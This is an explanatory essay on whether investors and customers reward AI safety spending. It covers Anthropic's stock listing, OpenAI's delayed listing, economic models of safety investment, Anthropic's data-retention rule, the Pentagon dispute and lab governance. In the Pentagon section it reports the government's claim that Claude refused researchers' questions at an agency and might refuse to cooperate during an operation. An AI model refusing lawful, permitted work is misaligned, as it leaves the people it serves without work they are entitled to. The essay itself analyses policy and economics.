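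This could change quickly. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion, but by November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The company has promised to spend several times its cash on computing. A responsible fund would have the most influence in a slump, when ordinary investors became cautious and the company still had to pay those bills.

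Few of the large buyers seem likely to accept a loss to prevent harm elsewhere. Index funds buy the shares in an index regardless of what each company spends on safety. The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion, according to Randall (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use, so it gains when they build more.

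The amount needed is also large. In the worked example, the fund's loss was 11% of the outside capital. The same share of the $107.3 billion Anthropic initially raised in its offering and private sale would be about $12 billion. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because nobody has measured the costs and profits that determine it.

Oehmke and Opp also assume that investors can write the firm's choice of method into a contract, and that responsible investors act together, like one large fund. Neither is easy with AI labs, which don't publish their safety budgets. On this theory, responsible investors now have little power over the richest labs, but they may have more over a smaller lab that can't raise all the money it wants.

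### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October, before setting the price or number of shares. It priced the shares on 18 November, and trading began the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Point of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade |
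| 19 November | $97.17 | First close, 17% above the offer price |
| 24 November | $79.42 | Lowest price of the day |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price of the day |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Close |

At the first day's close, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion based on the shares outstanding, or $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others may receive later. Comparisons that mix the two counts exaggerate the fall that followed. Nolan, for example, gives a value of $1.76 trillion at the first close and says it later slipped towards $1 trillion, which would be a drop of about 43%. The first figure appears to use the larger count and the second the smaller. The share price fell 24% from the first close to its low on 25 November.

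The price then rose by 64% in eight days, and it seems unlikely that investors changed their minds that much about Anthropic's safety spending. The Straits Times instead linked the earlier fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares, doubts about the cost of data centres and rising interest rates. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* mentioned public concern about AI safety after a series of hacking incidents, but did not say that investors had sold for that reason.

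Buying by index funds may have helped the recovery. After trading closed on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). JPMorgan had already predicted that index funds would need to buy about $12.7 billion of the shares, as *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports. Traders who expected these purchases could buy shares before the funds did.

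Amodei made his public promise about safety on the first day, and the shares closed well below their opening price. The drop does not show that investors punished the promise, because US share indexes also fell that day, and The Paypers, citing Reuters, attributed the drop to investors taking early profits.

The cuts in Anthropic's valuation before the listing are no clearer as evidence. The public filing, with its long warnings about AI risk, came out during the weeks when buyers were lowering their estimates. In the same period, the company briefed investors on its finances and the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4% in one day. Any of these might have led investors to lower their offers.

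Even a price change with a single known cause would combine opposite opinions about safety spending. One investor may pay less because he fears a disaster, and may want the lab to spend more on preventing it. Another may pay less because she thinks the lab already spends too much.

### Why did OpenAI put off its listing?

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but doesn't plan to sell shares to the public before 2027. In an interview that Fortune published on 12 September 2026, Altman called a listing at that time "ill-advised". He later told OpenAI's developer conference that the company would not list until it could make confident claims about the safety of its increasingly capable models. According to Mint, he said listing during a major change in capabilities and safety requirements could pressure the company to put investors' expectations before safety.

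If Altman meant this, he expects public shareholders to punish some safety decisions, or at least make them harder. That expectation could itself affect safety spending, because a chief executive who believes shareholders dislike delays may avoid delays without checking whether this is true.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine the company's business or revenue growth, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If she is right, shareholders who understood the business would have little reason to object to a delay. Her view is compatible with Altman's if he fears short-term reactions to quarterly results and she was thinking about sales over several years.

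Altman's explanation may also be incomplete. A listed company has to publish its accounts and describe its risks, which would have been awkward for OpenAI after a summer of security incidents. OpenAI also still had to win over investors after postponing the listing. In October it was hurrying to secure private commitments before Anthropic's debut, and it told investors that growth had accelerated since it launched its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Reuters sources cited by The Paypers. Private investors can demand growth too, though they don't set a new price every day and often can't sell quickly.

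Anthropic's leaders made the opposite choice. Amodei argued on the day of the listing that the money strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing. A lab with more cash can better afford a delay, but it may also sign larger contracts for computing power and so become more dependent on rapid growth.

### Do the safety warnings call for a lower price?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that investors would demand a substantial discount if the labs' safety warnings were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Companies must disclose known risks before they list, so he was treating the warnings as a financial matter. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, reported a "huge appetite" for shares in the leading AI companies. He benefits if other investors want those shares, but the orders for Anthropic's shares a few weeks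 later supported his claim.

Strong demand doesn't prove Palihapitiya wrong. Buyers may doubt the warnings, or they may believe them and still expect profits large enough to justify the price. PitchBook, a research firm, had estimated Anthropic's value at $79 a share, so the first day's close showed no obvious discount. But that comparison is weak, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the danger.

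The size of the danger also affects whether investors should want safety spending. Suppose a lab would be worth 100 if nothing could go wrong, and investors see a 10% chance of an accident that makes its shares worthless. They would pay 90. A safety programme that costs 3 and halves the risk would raise the price to 97 × 0.95, or about 92. If investors see only a 2% chance, they would pay 98 without the programme and about 96 with it. In this example investors reward the programme only if they put the risk above roughly 6%, so those who dismiss warnings of an accident would punish the spending.

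The risk of human extinction may hardly affect this calculation. Randall reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Every company's shares would be worthless after that, so the risk gives a selfish investor little reason to discount Anthropic's shares more than a supermarket chain's. Palihapitiya's argument applies better to an accident that ruins one lab and leaves the rest of the economy working.

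Shareholders also ignore part of the cost of such an accident because they can lose only what they invested. The company warns in its prospectus that damages could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and victims would bear any harm it could not pay for. A discount that satisfied shareholders would therefore understate the danger to everyone else.

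Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, offered another reason for investors' calm. After Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Luria said that investors would not necessarily object, since the companies weren't promising to stop training models or to stop buying computing power. If he is right, investors were reacting to what labs did rather than what they said, and we can't tell from their calm how they would treat a lab that gave up a lot of revenue for safety.

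David Hsu of the Wharton School was more critical, telling CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz noticed that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make the company sound normal. Anthropic may have thought public investors would prefer this.

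### Shareholder votes

Shareholders at large listed technology companies can propose that the board publish a report or set up a committee. The other shareholders then vote on the proposal, and the result is usually advisory. The investment firm Arjuna Capital used this process to ask three companies to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Amazon shareholders voted on a proposal for a board committee to oversee AI.

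| Company | Meeting | Request | Approximate share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Board committee on AI | 10% |

All four proposals failed, but the totals for Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so the 17% of votes in favour there equals over 40% of the votes he doesn't control. Alphabet's founders control about 51%, and by the same calculation roughly 37% of the other votes were in favour. Both estimates assume that everybody voted.

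Four votes are a small sample, and none was about safety spending. A report on misinformation costs a company very little, so a shareholder could support one and still oppose a six-month delay to a model. Others might have voted against a report because they thought the company already published enough. The votes show that a substantial minority wanted more information or oversight, but not how much profit they would give up for safety.

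### Share prices after safety news

An event study could get closer to an answer. Researchers take a set of announcements and compare the company's share price after each one with the price they would expect from movements in the wider market. They use the average difference to estimate what investors thought of the news. To study safety spending, they would need unexpected announcements that a lab was raising or cutting it, made when there was little other news.

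Such announcements are hard to find. Microsoft's shares fell by about 1.7% on the Friday in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and rose by about 2% on the Monday, when Microsoft said it would hire him. These movements are almost no evidence of investors' attitude to safety, because investors were probably judging Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology and staff, and Friday's news came shortly before the market closed.

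AI shares also fell around the world on 14 September 2026, after Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Randall attributes the fall to worries that slower development would hurt companies across the sector. Altman had announced that same weekend that he would defer OpenAI's listing, and an Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a public warning. Many of the shares that fell were in companies that sell chips or data-centre services and would lose orders if every lab slowed down. Investors in these companies could dislike an industry-wide slowdown but care little about how much one lab spends on safety.

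Anthropic is a better subject because it does little besides AI, but it had traded for only ten days by 3 December. Its price also moves too much for a small reaction to a single announcement to stand out. If unexplained daily movements are typically about 5%, the uncertainty in an average over n separate announcements is about 5% ÷ √n. To detect a true reaction of 2% with reasonable confidence, researchers would want to reduce that uncertainty to about 1%, which takes 25 announcements. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that investors are still working out how to value the company. Daily movements may shrink as Anthropic publishes more results, and researchers would then need fewer announcements.

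## Do customers pay for safer AI models?

Customers have good reason to pay for safety that protects them, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. They may even resent a safeguard of the second kind if it lets the developer keep copies of what their employees type.

Customers see the drawbacks of safeguards more easily than the benefits. A business can try two models on its own tasks and count how often each one refuses. It treats a refusal as a failed task, just as if the model had been unable to help. It can't compare the models' risk of disaster in the same way, because serious accidents are rare and neither model may have caused one yet.

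Some safeguards protect users from harm they may not recognise. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". A lonely user may prefer a chatbot that always agrees with him. That preference can also affect sales to businesses, because Anthropic expects people who like Claude for personal use to recommend it at work.

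### Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT models how an AI provider can profit from safety even if it suffers nothing when its model causes an accident. The provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it is willing to pay for a safer model.

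The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each business negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each business decides how much to add to the model's safety itself, for example by training it further on private data.
4. The businesses choose how much to produce and compete for consumers.

A business's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b ÷ N^β

Here N is the effective amount of safety training data, and a is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the extra cost of accidents, which shrinks as N grows. A larger b means accidents are more expensive for the business, and a larger β means extra data reduces them faster. The provider's data is less useful than a business's own, because it isn't specific to that business's tasks. If the provider supplies n data points and the business adds k, then N = k + n^ρ, where ρ is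 between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten agencies whose products are partly interchangeable, that β is 1, and that each unit of an agency's own data costs 1. Accidents cost an agency 400 ÷ N in lost profit if its rivals' safety stays the same. It does best with N at 20, where it loses 20 to accidents and the data costs another 20. (Tsoy's formula for this target is (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β)), where A is the profit an agency loses when its unit cost rises by 1, and λ is the price of its data. In the example bA is 400, so the target is √400.)

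### Why might customers spend too much on safety and the provider too little?

Competition makes each agency spend more on safety than is best for the agencies' combined profit. An agency that becomes safer has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. If all ten become safer together, none gains business from the rest, and competition passes part of the saving to travellers as lower prices. In the example, when all ten choose the same N, accidents cost each agency only 100 ÷ N in profit. The agencies would do best to agree on N = 10, where accidents and data would cost each of them 20 in total, compared with 25 at N = 20. But no agency cuts back to 10 alone, because it would be worse off by 10.

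This spending is excessive from the industry's point of view. Tsoy also compares it with the best level on a wider measure, which adds consumers' gains from cheaper products, and finds that businesses can exceed that level too when many of them sell similar things. In the example, that level is about 19.4, so the agencies overshoot it only slightly. Neither measure directly counts the harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy treats separately. A regulator who cared about that harm would have less reason to object to the extra spending.

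The provider's safety work helps all ten agencies, but the provider receives only part of what they gain. Suppose its n data points are worth √n to each agency, each point costs the provider 0.5, and its fees bring in half of what the agencies save by buying less data of their own.

| Provider's data points | Agencies' total saving | Provider's cost | Provider's profit from the investment | Combined gain |
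|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Supplying 100 points would be best for the provider and agencies together, but the provider stops at 25 because that maximizes its profit. By the time it negotiates fees, it has already spent the money and can't recover it by threatening to walk away. The agencies could all gain by paying it extra to supply 100 points, but no single agency wants to pay because the other nine would share the benefit.

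The provider's reluctance doesn't reduce safety in this example. If the provider contributes 25 points, which are worth 5 to each agency, the agencies add 15 each. If it contributes 100, they add 10 each. N is 20 in both cases, and the only difference is that the agencies pay separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. Low investment by the provider can reduce final safety only when the businesses have stopped adding their own data. This can happen when there are so many businesses that even half of their combined savings justifies a large investment by the provider.

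In Tsoy's model, the provider invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges per token (a small unit of text). A per-token charge raises a business's cost for each unit of output, so the provider gets less of the value that safety creates.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The main model has one provider, so customers can't switch to a rival lab.
- The provider isn't liable for accidents and its reputation doesn't suffer from them. Tsoy reports that the results are similar if it is liable.
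- The accidents are everyday errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and nobody could easily estimate how much extra data would reduce the chance of an event that has never happened.
- Customers know how safe the model is when they negotiate. If they couldn't tell, a safer model wouldn't earn a higher fee.

The formula also includes harm to outsiders only if that harm leads to fines or a damaged reputation for the customer. A safeguard that stops terrorists from misusing the model may save the travel agencies nothing, in which case they would pay nothing extra for it. Higher fines for accidents would increase b and therefore safety spending, but they would also reduce profits and might discourage businesses from using AI.

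### When weak safety rules make products less safe

A law could require AI products to meet a minimum level of safety if customers don't pay for enough of it. In Tsoy's model, such a rule never lowers total investment in safety, as long as it isn't so strict that it drives away the provider or its customers. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule can reduce safety if it applies only to the businesses that adapt a model for their own field.

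Their simplest model has one general developer and one specialist. The two first agree how to share the revenue, which rises in proportion to the product's final safety. The developer then brings the AI model to some level of safety, and the specialist adds more. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. In the table, the cost and revenue parameters are 1 and the two split the revenue equally.

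| Minimum safety rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule of 0.40 lowers the level the product reaches from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if the developer does nothing. By doing nothing, the developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. The specialist then has to do all the work, and continues because it still makes a small profit. A rule of 0.30 would have no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by doing nothing.

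A stronger rule that covers both companies doubles the product's safety and makes both better off. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this, because the specialist would profit by doing less once the developer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs matter because they determine how a customer responds when the provider does less. Without a rule, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. If the developer stopped investing, safety and the developer's revenue would therefore fall by half. The weak rule protects the developer from part of that loss. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of data costs the same, and businesses aim for a fixed total (20 in the travel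 agency example). They already make up for anything the provider leaves out, so a rule below 20 changes nothing.

The timing of payment also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the developer keeps its agreed share of the revenue and pays none of the specialist's costs. In Tsoy's paper, the provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, and the fee depends on what the customer expects to have left after paying for its own safety work. If the provider does less safety work, the customer has to spend more and the fee falls.

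Tsoy's assumption seems reasonable for faults that customers can fix themselves. A bank can test a chatbot on its own products and add filters for bad advice. But if a lab skipped research on whether the model might deceive its users, the bank probably can't make up for that, or could do so only at rapidly rising cost. Laufer and colleagues' warning about weak rules for customers is more relevant to that kind of safety.

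### Customers' resistance to Anthropic's data rule

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, for 30 days to look for new kinds of cyberattack. This safeguard mainly protected people other than its customers. Anthropic said it would not use the data for training. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company acknowledged that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also expected real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

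Customers complained on social media. Those who disliked Anthropic's data retention rule had an alternative, because OpenAI offers eligible users of its most advanced models the option of having none of their data kept. In September, Anthropic announced a new system, which TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes as automated monitoring on customers' own clouds. An early version followed on 23 November.

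The new system still requires business customers to keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, but they can now do so on their own cloud services, and they hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack, and if it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert. Only the customer can see the data, and the customer decides what to do. Metz reports that Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms.

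This episode is good evidence that customers can change a safeguard. It doesn't show that they are indifferent to safety, because a law firm that refuses to hand over its clients' secrets is protecting those clients from a leak. When their own safety conflicted with that of outsiders, customers preferred their own. The compromise still protects outsiders, but probably less well. If an attacker works for the customer, the person who receives the alert may not want to act on it, and Anthropic can't read the records to check.

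The data rule plainly put business at risk, but it is less clear how many customers left, and the size of the loss is unknown. Mowshowitz lists the rule as one reason for Anthropic's difficulties in the third quarter, when revenue grew by about 45%, which he considered disappointing for the company. He also mentions that people disliked several of its other models, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and that some observers blamed the season. He says the prospectus discusses the rule on page 49, which is in its risk factors section. Metz reports complaints but no cancelled contracts.

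Anthropic's overall sales don't show whether customers pay for safety either. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September 2026, which means that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who had left or cut back. A lab growing that fast could lose many sales because of a safeguard and still report excellent figures. Customers may also have bought more for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the models' skill at writing code.

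### How much power do Anthropic's largest customers have?

In Tsoy's model, a provider with less bargaining power invests less in safety, because customers keep more of the benefit. A customer has more bargaining power if it can leave easily and the provider would struggle to replace it. Muppidi and Hirsch write in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. But Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could put heavy pressure on the company's margins if demand slows.

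Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Anthropic's reliance on its largest customers fell in the first nine months of 2026, when no customer accounted for more than 10% and the five largest together made up about 25%.

The New Republic, however, says that two business clients currently provide about a fifth of revenue, and that many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. This fits ITPro's figures only if each of the two provided close to 10% and the next three together provided about 5%. The New Republic may instead be loosely describing the 2025 figures.

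A customer that provides less than 10% of revenue can still have a lot of influence on safety spending, in either direction. Anthropic's revenue in those nine months was about $33 billion, so a customer that provided 8% of it would have paid more than $2.6 billion. If that customer threatened to leave over a safeguard, Anthropic would have a strong reason to change it. The customer could just as well demand stricter testing, since it would gain more from a safer model than a small business would.

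Cloud companies are in a similar position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The filing describes the three companies as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic.

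A company that both invests in a lab and sells its models has less need to guess what investors and customers expect of each other. It could pay for better safeguards as an investor and require them of any model it resells. Hakenes and Schliephake's households have this advantage when they adjust their investing and buying together. But the cloud companies also sell their own AI models, and the filing warns that they might favour those over Claude. They may have little interest in making Claude more attractive, and could resist any standard their own models didn't meet.

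### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision on 3 March.

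The designation allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products, whereas an ordinary customer who dislikes a safeguard can only take its own business elsewhere. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had told some contractors to remove those products from certain systems and from work they delivered to the government. Even a contractor that was happy with the safeguards could therefore have to give up Claude for that work.

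Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the government under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

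The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

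In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic defeated the first designation, but the second remains in force unless the company wins this case too.

The restrictions in this dispute mainly protected outsiders, such as people the government might watch or attack. The Pentagon argued that they made the product less reliable, and the appeals court accepted that view. A military buyer might still pay well for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but the Pentagon was unwilling to let the seller decide what it could do with the model.

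The dispute could also discourage other customers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns the dispute may cause significant reputational harm however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that the company warns of possible "material revenue losses". Companies list many risks that never materialise, so these warnings are weak evidence that customers left.

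Anthropic's sales grew quickly in the months after the designation, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. Any loss of government work was therefore small compared with the growth in other sales, although nobody can tell how much faster sales would have grown without the dispute. Demand for AI was rising across the market, so it would be a mistake to credit the growth to Anthropic's principles.

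The effect on other labs may matter more. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the ruling could discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards. A lab that saw Anthropic lose federal customers could decide to accept any lawful use from the start. The officials were supporting Anthropic's case and predicting how labs would behave, so their filing doesn't show that any lab has weakened its safeguards for this reason.

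### What customers say and what they pay

Researchers can survey customers about how much extra they would pay for a safer model, but customers don't have to spend the amount they state. Purchases are better evidence, although they are hard to interpret when models differ in price, speed and capability as well as safety.

The software company Zapier asked 500 US executives about their dependence on AI suppliers. ITPro reports that 47% of businesses in the poll would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. The question wasn't about safety or price, but the result suggests that many customers care a great deal about uninterrupted service.

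Customers' concern about losing access to a model could encourage or discourage safety spending. They might pay more for a lab that is less likely to have an accident and shut down a model. They might also avoid a cautious lab because it is more willing to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on them. The company disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Although the government caused the interruption, customers whose work stopped may remember only that Claude was unavailable.

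A lab could measure the safety premium more directly by offering randomly chosen customers the same model with an additional safeguard at different prices, and recording how many accepted it. If, for example, 60% accepted the safeguard when it was free, 35% when it added 2% to the bill and 10% when it added 5%, the lab would learn roughly what it was worth to them. The lab would need to test safeguards against leaks and against misuse by strangers separately, since customers might pay for the first and reject the second even if it were free.

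Anthropic's data rule allows a rougher test based on real purchases. The company could compare customers who mostly used the affected models with similar customers who mostly used its other models. If the first group's spending grew by 20% between June and September and the second group's grew by 30%, the rule might have reduced growth by 10 percentage points. The evidence would be stronger if the gap closed after November, when customers could store the data themselves. Anthropic has the sales records for this comparison, but outsiders could make it only if the company published them. Even then, the two groups might differ for reasons unrelated to the rule.

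## Which contracts protect safety spending?

A contract can set out what investors and customers must each do, so that neither has to guess about the other. But AI labs' firmest contracts commit them to paying for computing power, and most of their safety promises are easier to change.

### How does a binding promise change expectations?

In the earlier worked example, a safety programme costs a lab's investor 10 and earns 20x, where x is the share of customers who ask for it. Suppose the lab signs a contract to run the programme or pay its customers a penalty of 12. Even if nobody asks, the investor loses 10 by funding the programme and 12 by refusing, so funding it is better whatever customers do. A customer who knows this gains 4 by asking, so customers ask, the investor makes a net 10, and the lab doesn't pay the penalty.

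Customers could instead promise to buy only from labs with the programme. If 60% of them signed contracts to do so, an investor would gain 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2 by funding the programme.

Either promise works only if people believe it. If customers think the lab will keep its word with probability q, each expects to gain 8q − 4 by asking. When q is below one half, they don't ask, and the promise changes nothing. Their estimate of q should depend on who can enforce the contract, who can amend it, and whether they can see its terms.

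### Who can override whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law only stockholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom Claude harms can't sue under this duty, although the directors must weigh their interests. A court would normally accept a decision by informed directors with no personal stake in it. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to disclose its safety spending.

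A company's board and the holders of a majority of its votes can together give up public benefit status, unless the company's charter is stricter. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes, but they would also need support from at least one director whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects.

The company has five classes of stock, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes from the amended prospectus.

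| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

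The remaining founders have one vote each and decide by majority how to use the Class F share, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four people can therefore settle most questions put to a general stockholder vote. The founders also effectively choose the three directors whom the Trust doesn't elect, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

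The Trust exercises its power through the other four directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It could elect directors willing to do so or to hold back a model, and they would outnumber the founders' choices by four to three. None of these powers sets a minimum for safety spending.

The founders can remove the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, according to NPR. Any one founder can therefore block its removal. Employees who hold shares would have a lot of money at stake in such a vote. NPR puts their combined equity at about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 people.

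Before Anthropic's listing, a supermajority of its investors could end the Trust and remove its directors, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School wrote in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Fried called this a workable "kill switch" in an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Investors now also need every founder's consent. Customers who fear that shareholders will cut safety spending should therefore trust the arrangement more than before, but those who distrust the founders should not.

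For several years, outsiders could see little of the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule the trustees. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported the voting thresholds for changing the Trust, using the charter obtained from the State of Delaware, but raised the same concerns. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company's lawyers had described some of the Trust's powers, including a right to advance notice of certain important board actions. Notice gives the trustees time to object but doesn't let them stop the action.

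Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover. If the Trust's special stock also disappears, directors must still follow the public benefit provisions. Enforcement would then depend mostly on shareholders, who might be the people who wanted to spend less on safety.

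Strategic partners can't vote their Class N shares, but the shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. While a partner holds them, it can influence Anthropic only through its business contracts.

### Is OpenAI's foundation harder to overrule?

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of its directors, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions related to safety. On paper, this gives the Foundation more power than Anthropic's Trust, which elects only a majority of Anthropic's board.

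However, Fried told Gioino that nearly every OpenAI Foundation director also sits on the company's current board, which Altman selected himself. A committee is less likely to veto a release that its members have already approved as company directors. Fried thinks these directors are no more constrained than those who dismissed Altman in 2023, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon.

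The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's arrangement from outside the company. They supervise the nonprofit and obtained commitments from OpenAI before accepting the restructuring. Those commitments require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. An attorney general can act for the public without owning shares, but must first learn of a breach and be willing to bring a case.

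The attorneys general can also agree to change the terms. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for a change because its structure was lowering the price it could get in a listing. Investors who expect a change have less reason to treat the safety veto as permanent.

A veto that is hard to remove has dangers too, as the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's found. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the Israeli distributor, and several US states sold Unilever investments in response. Unilever then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice cream business.

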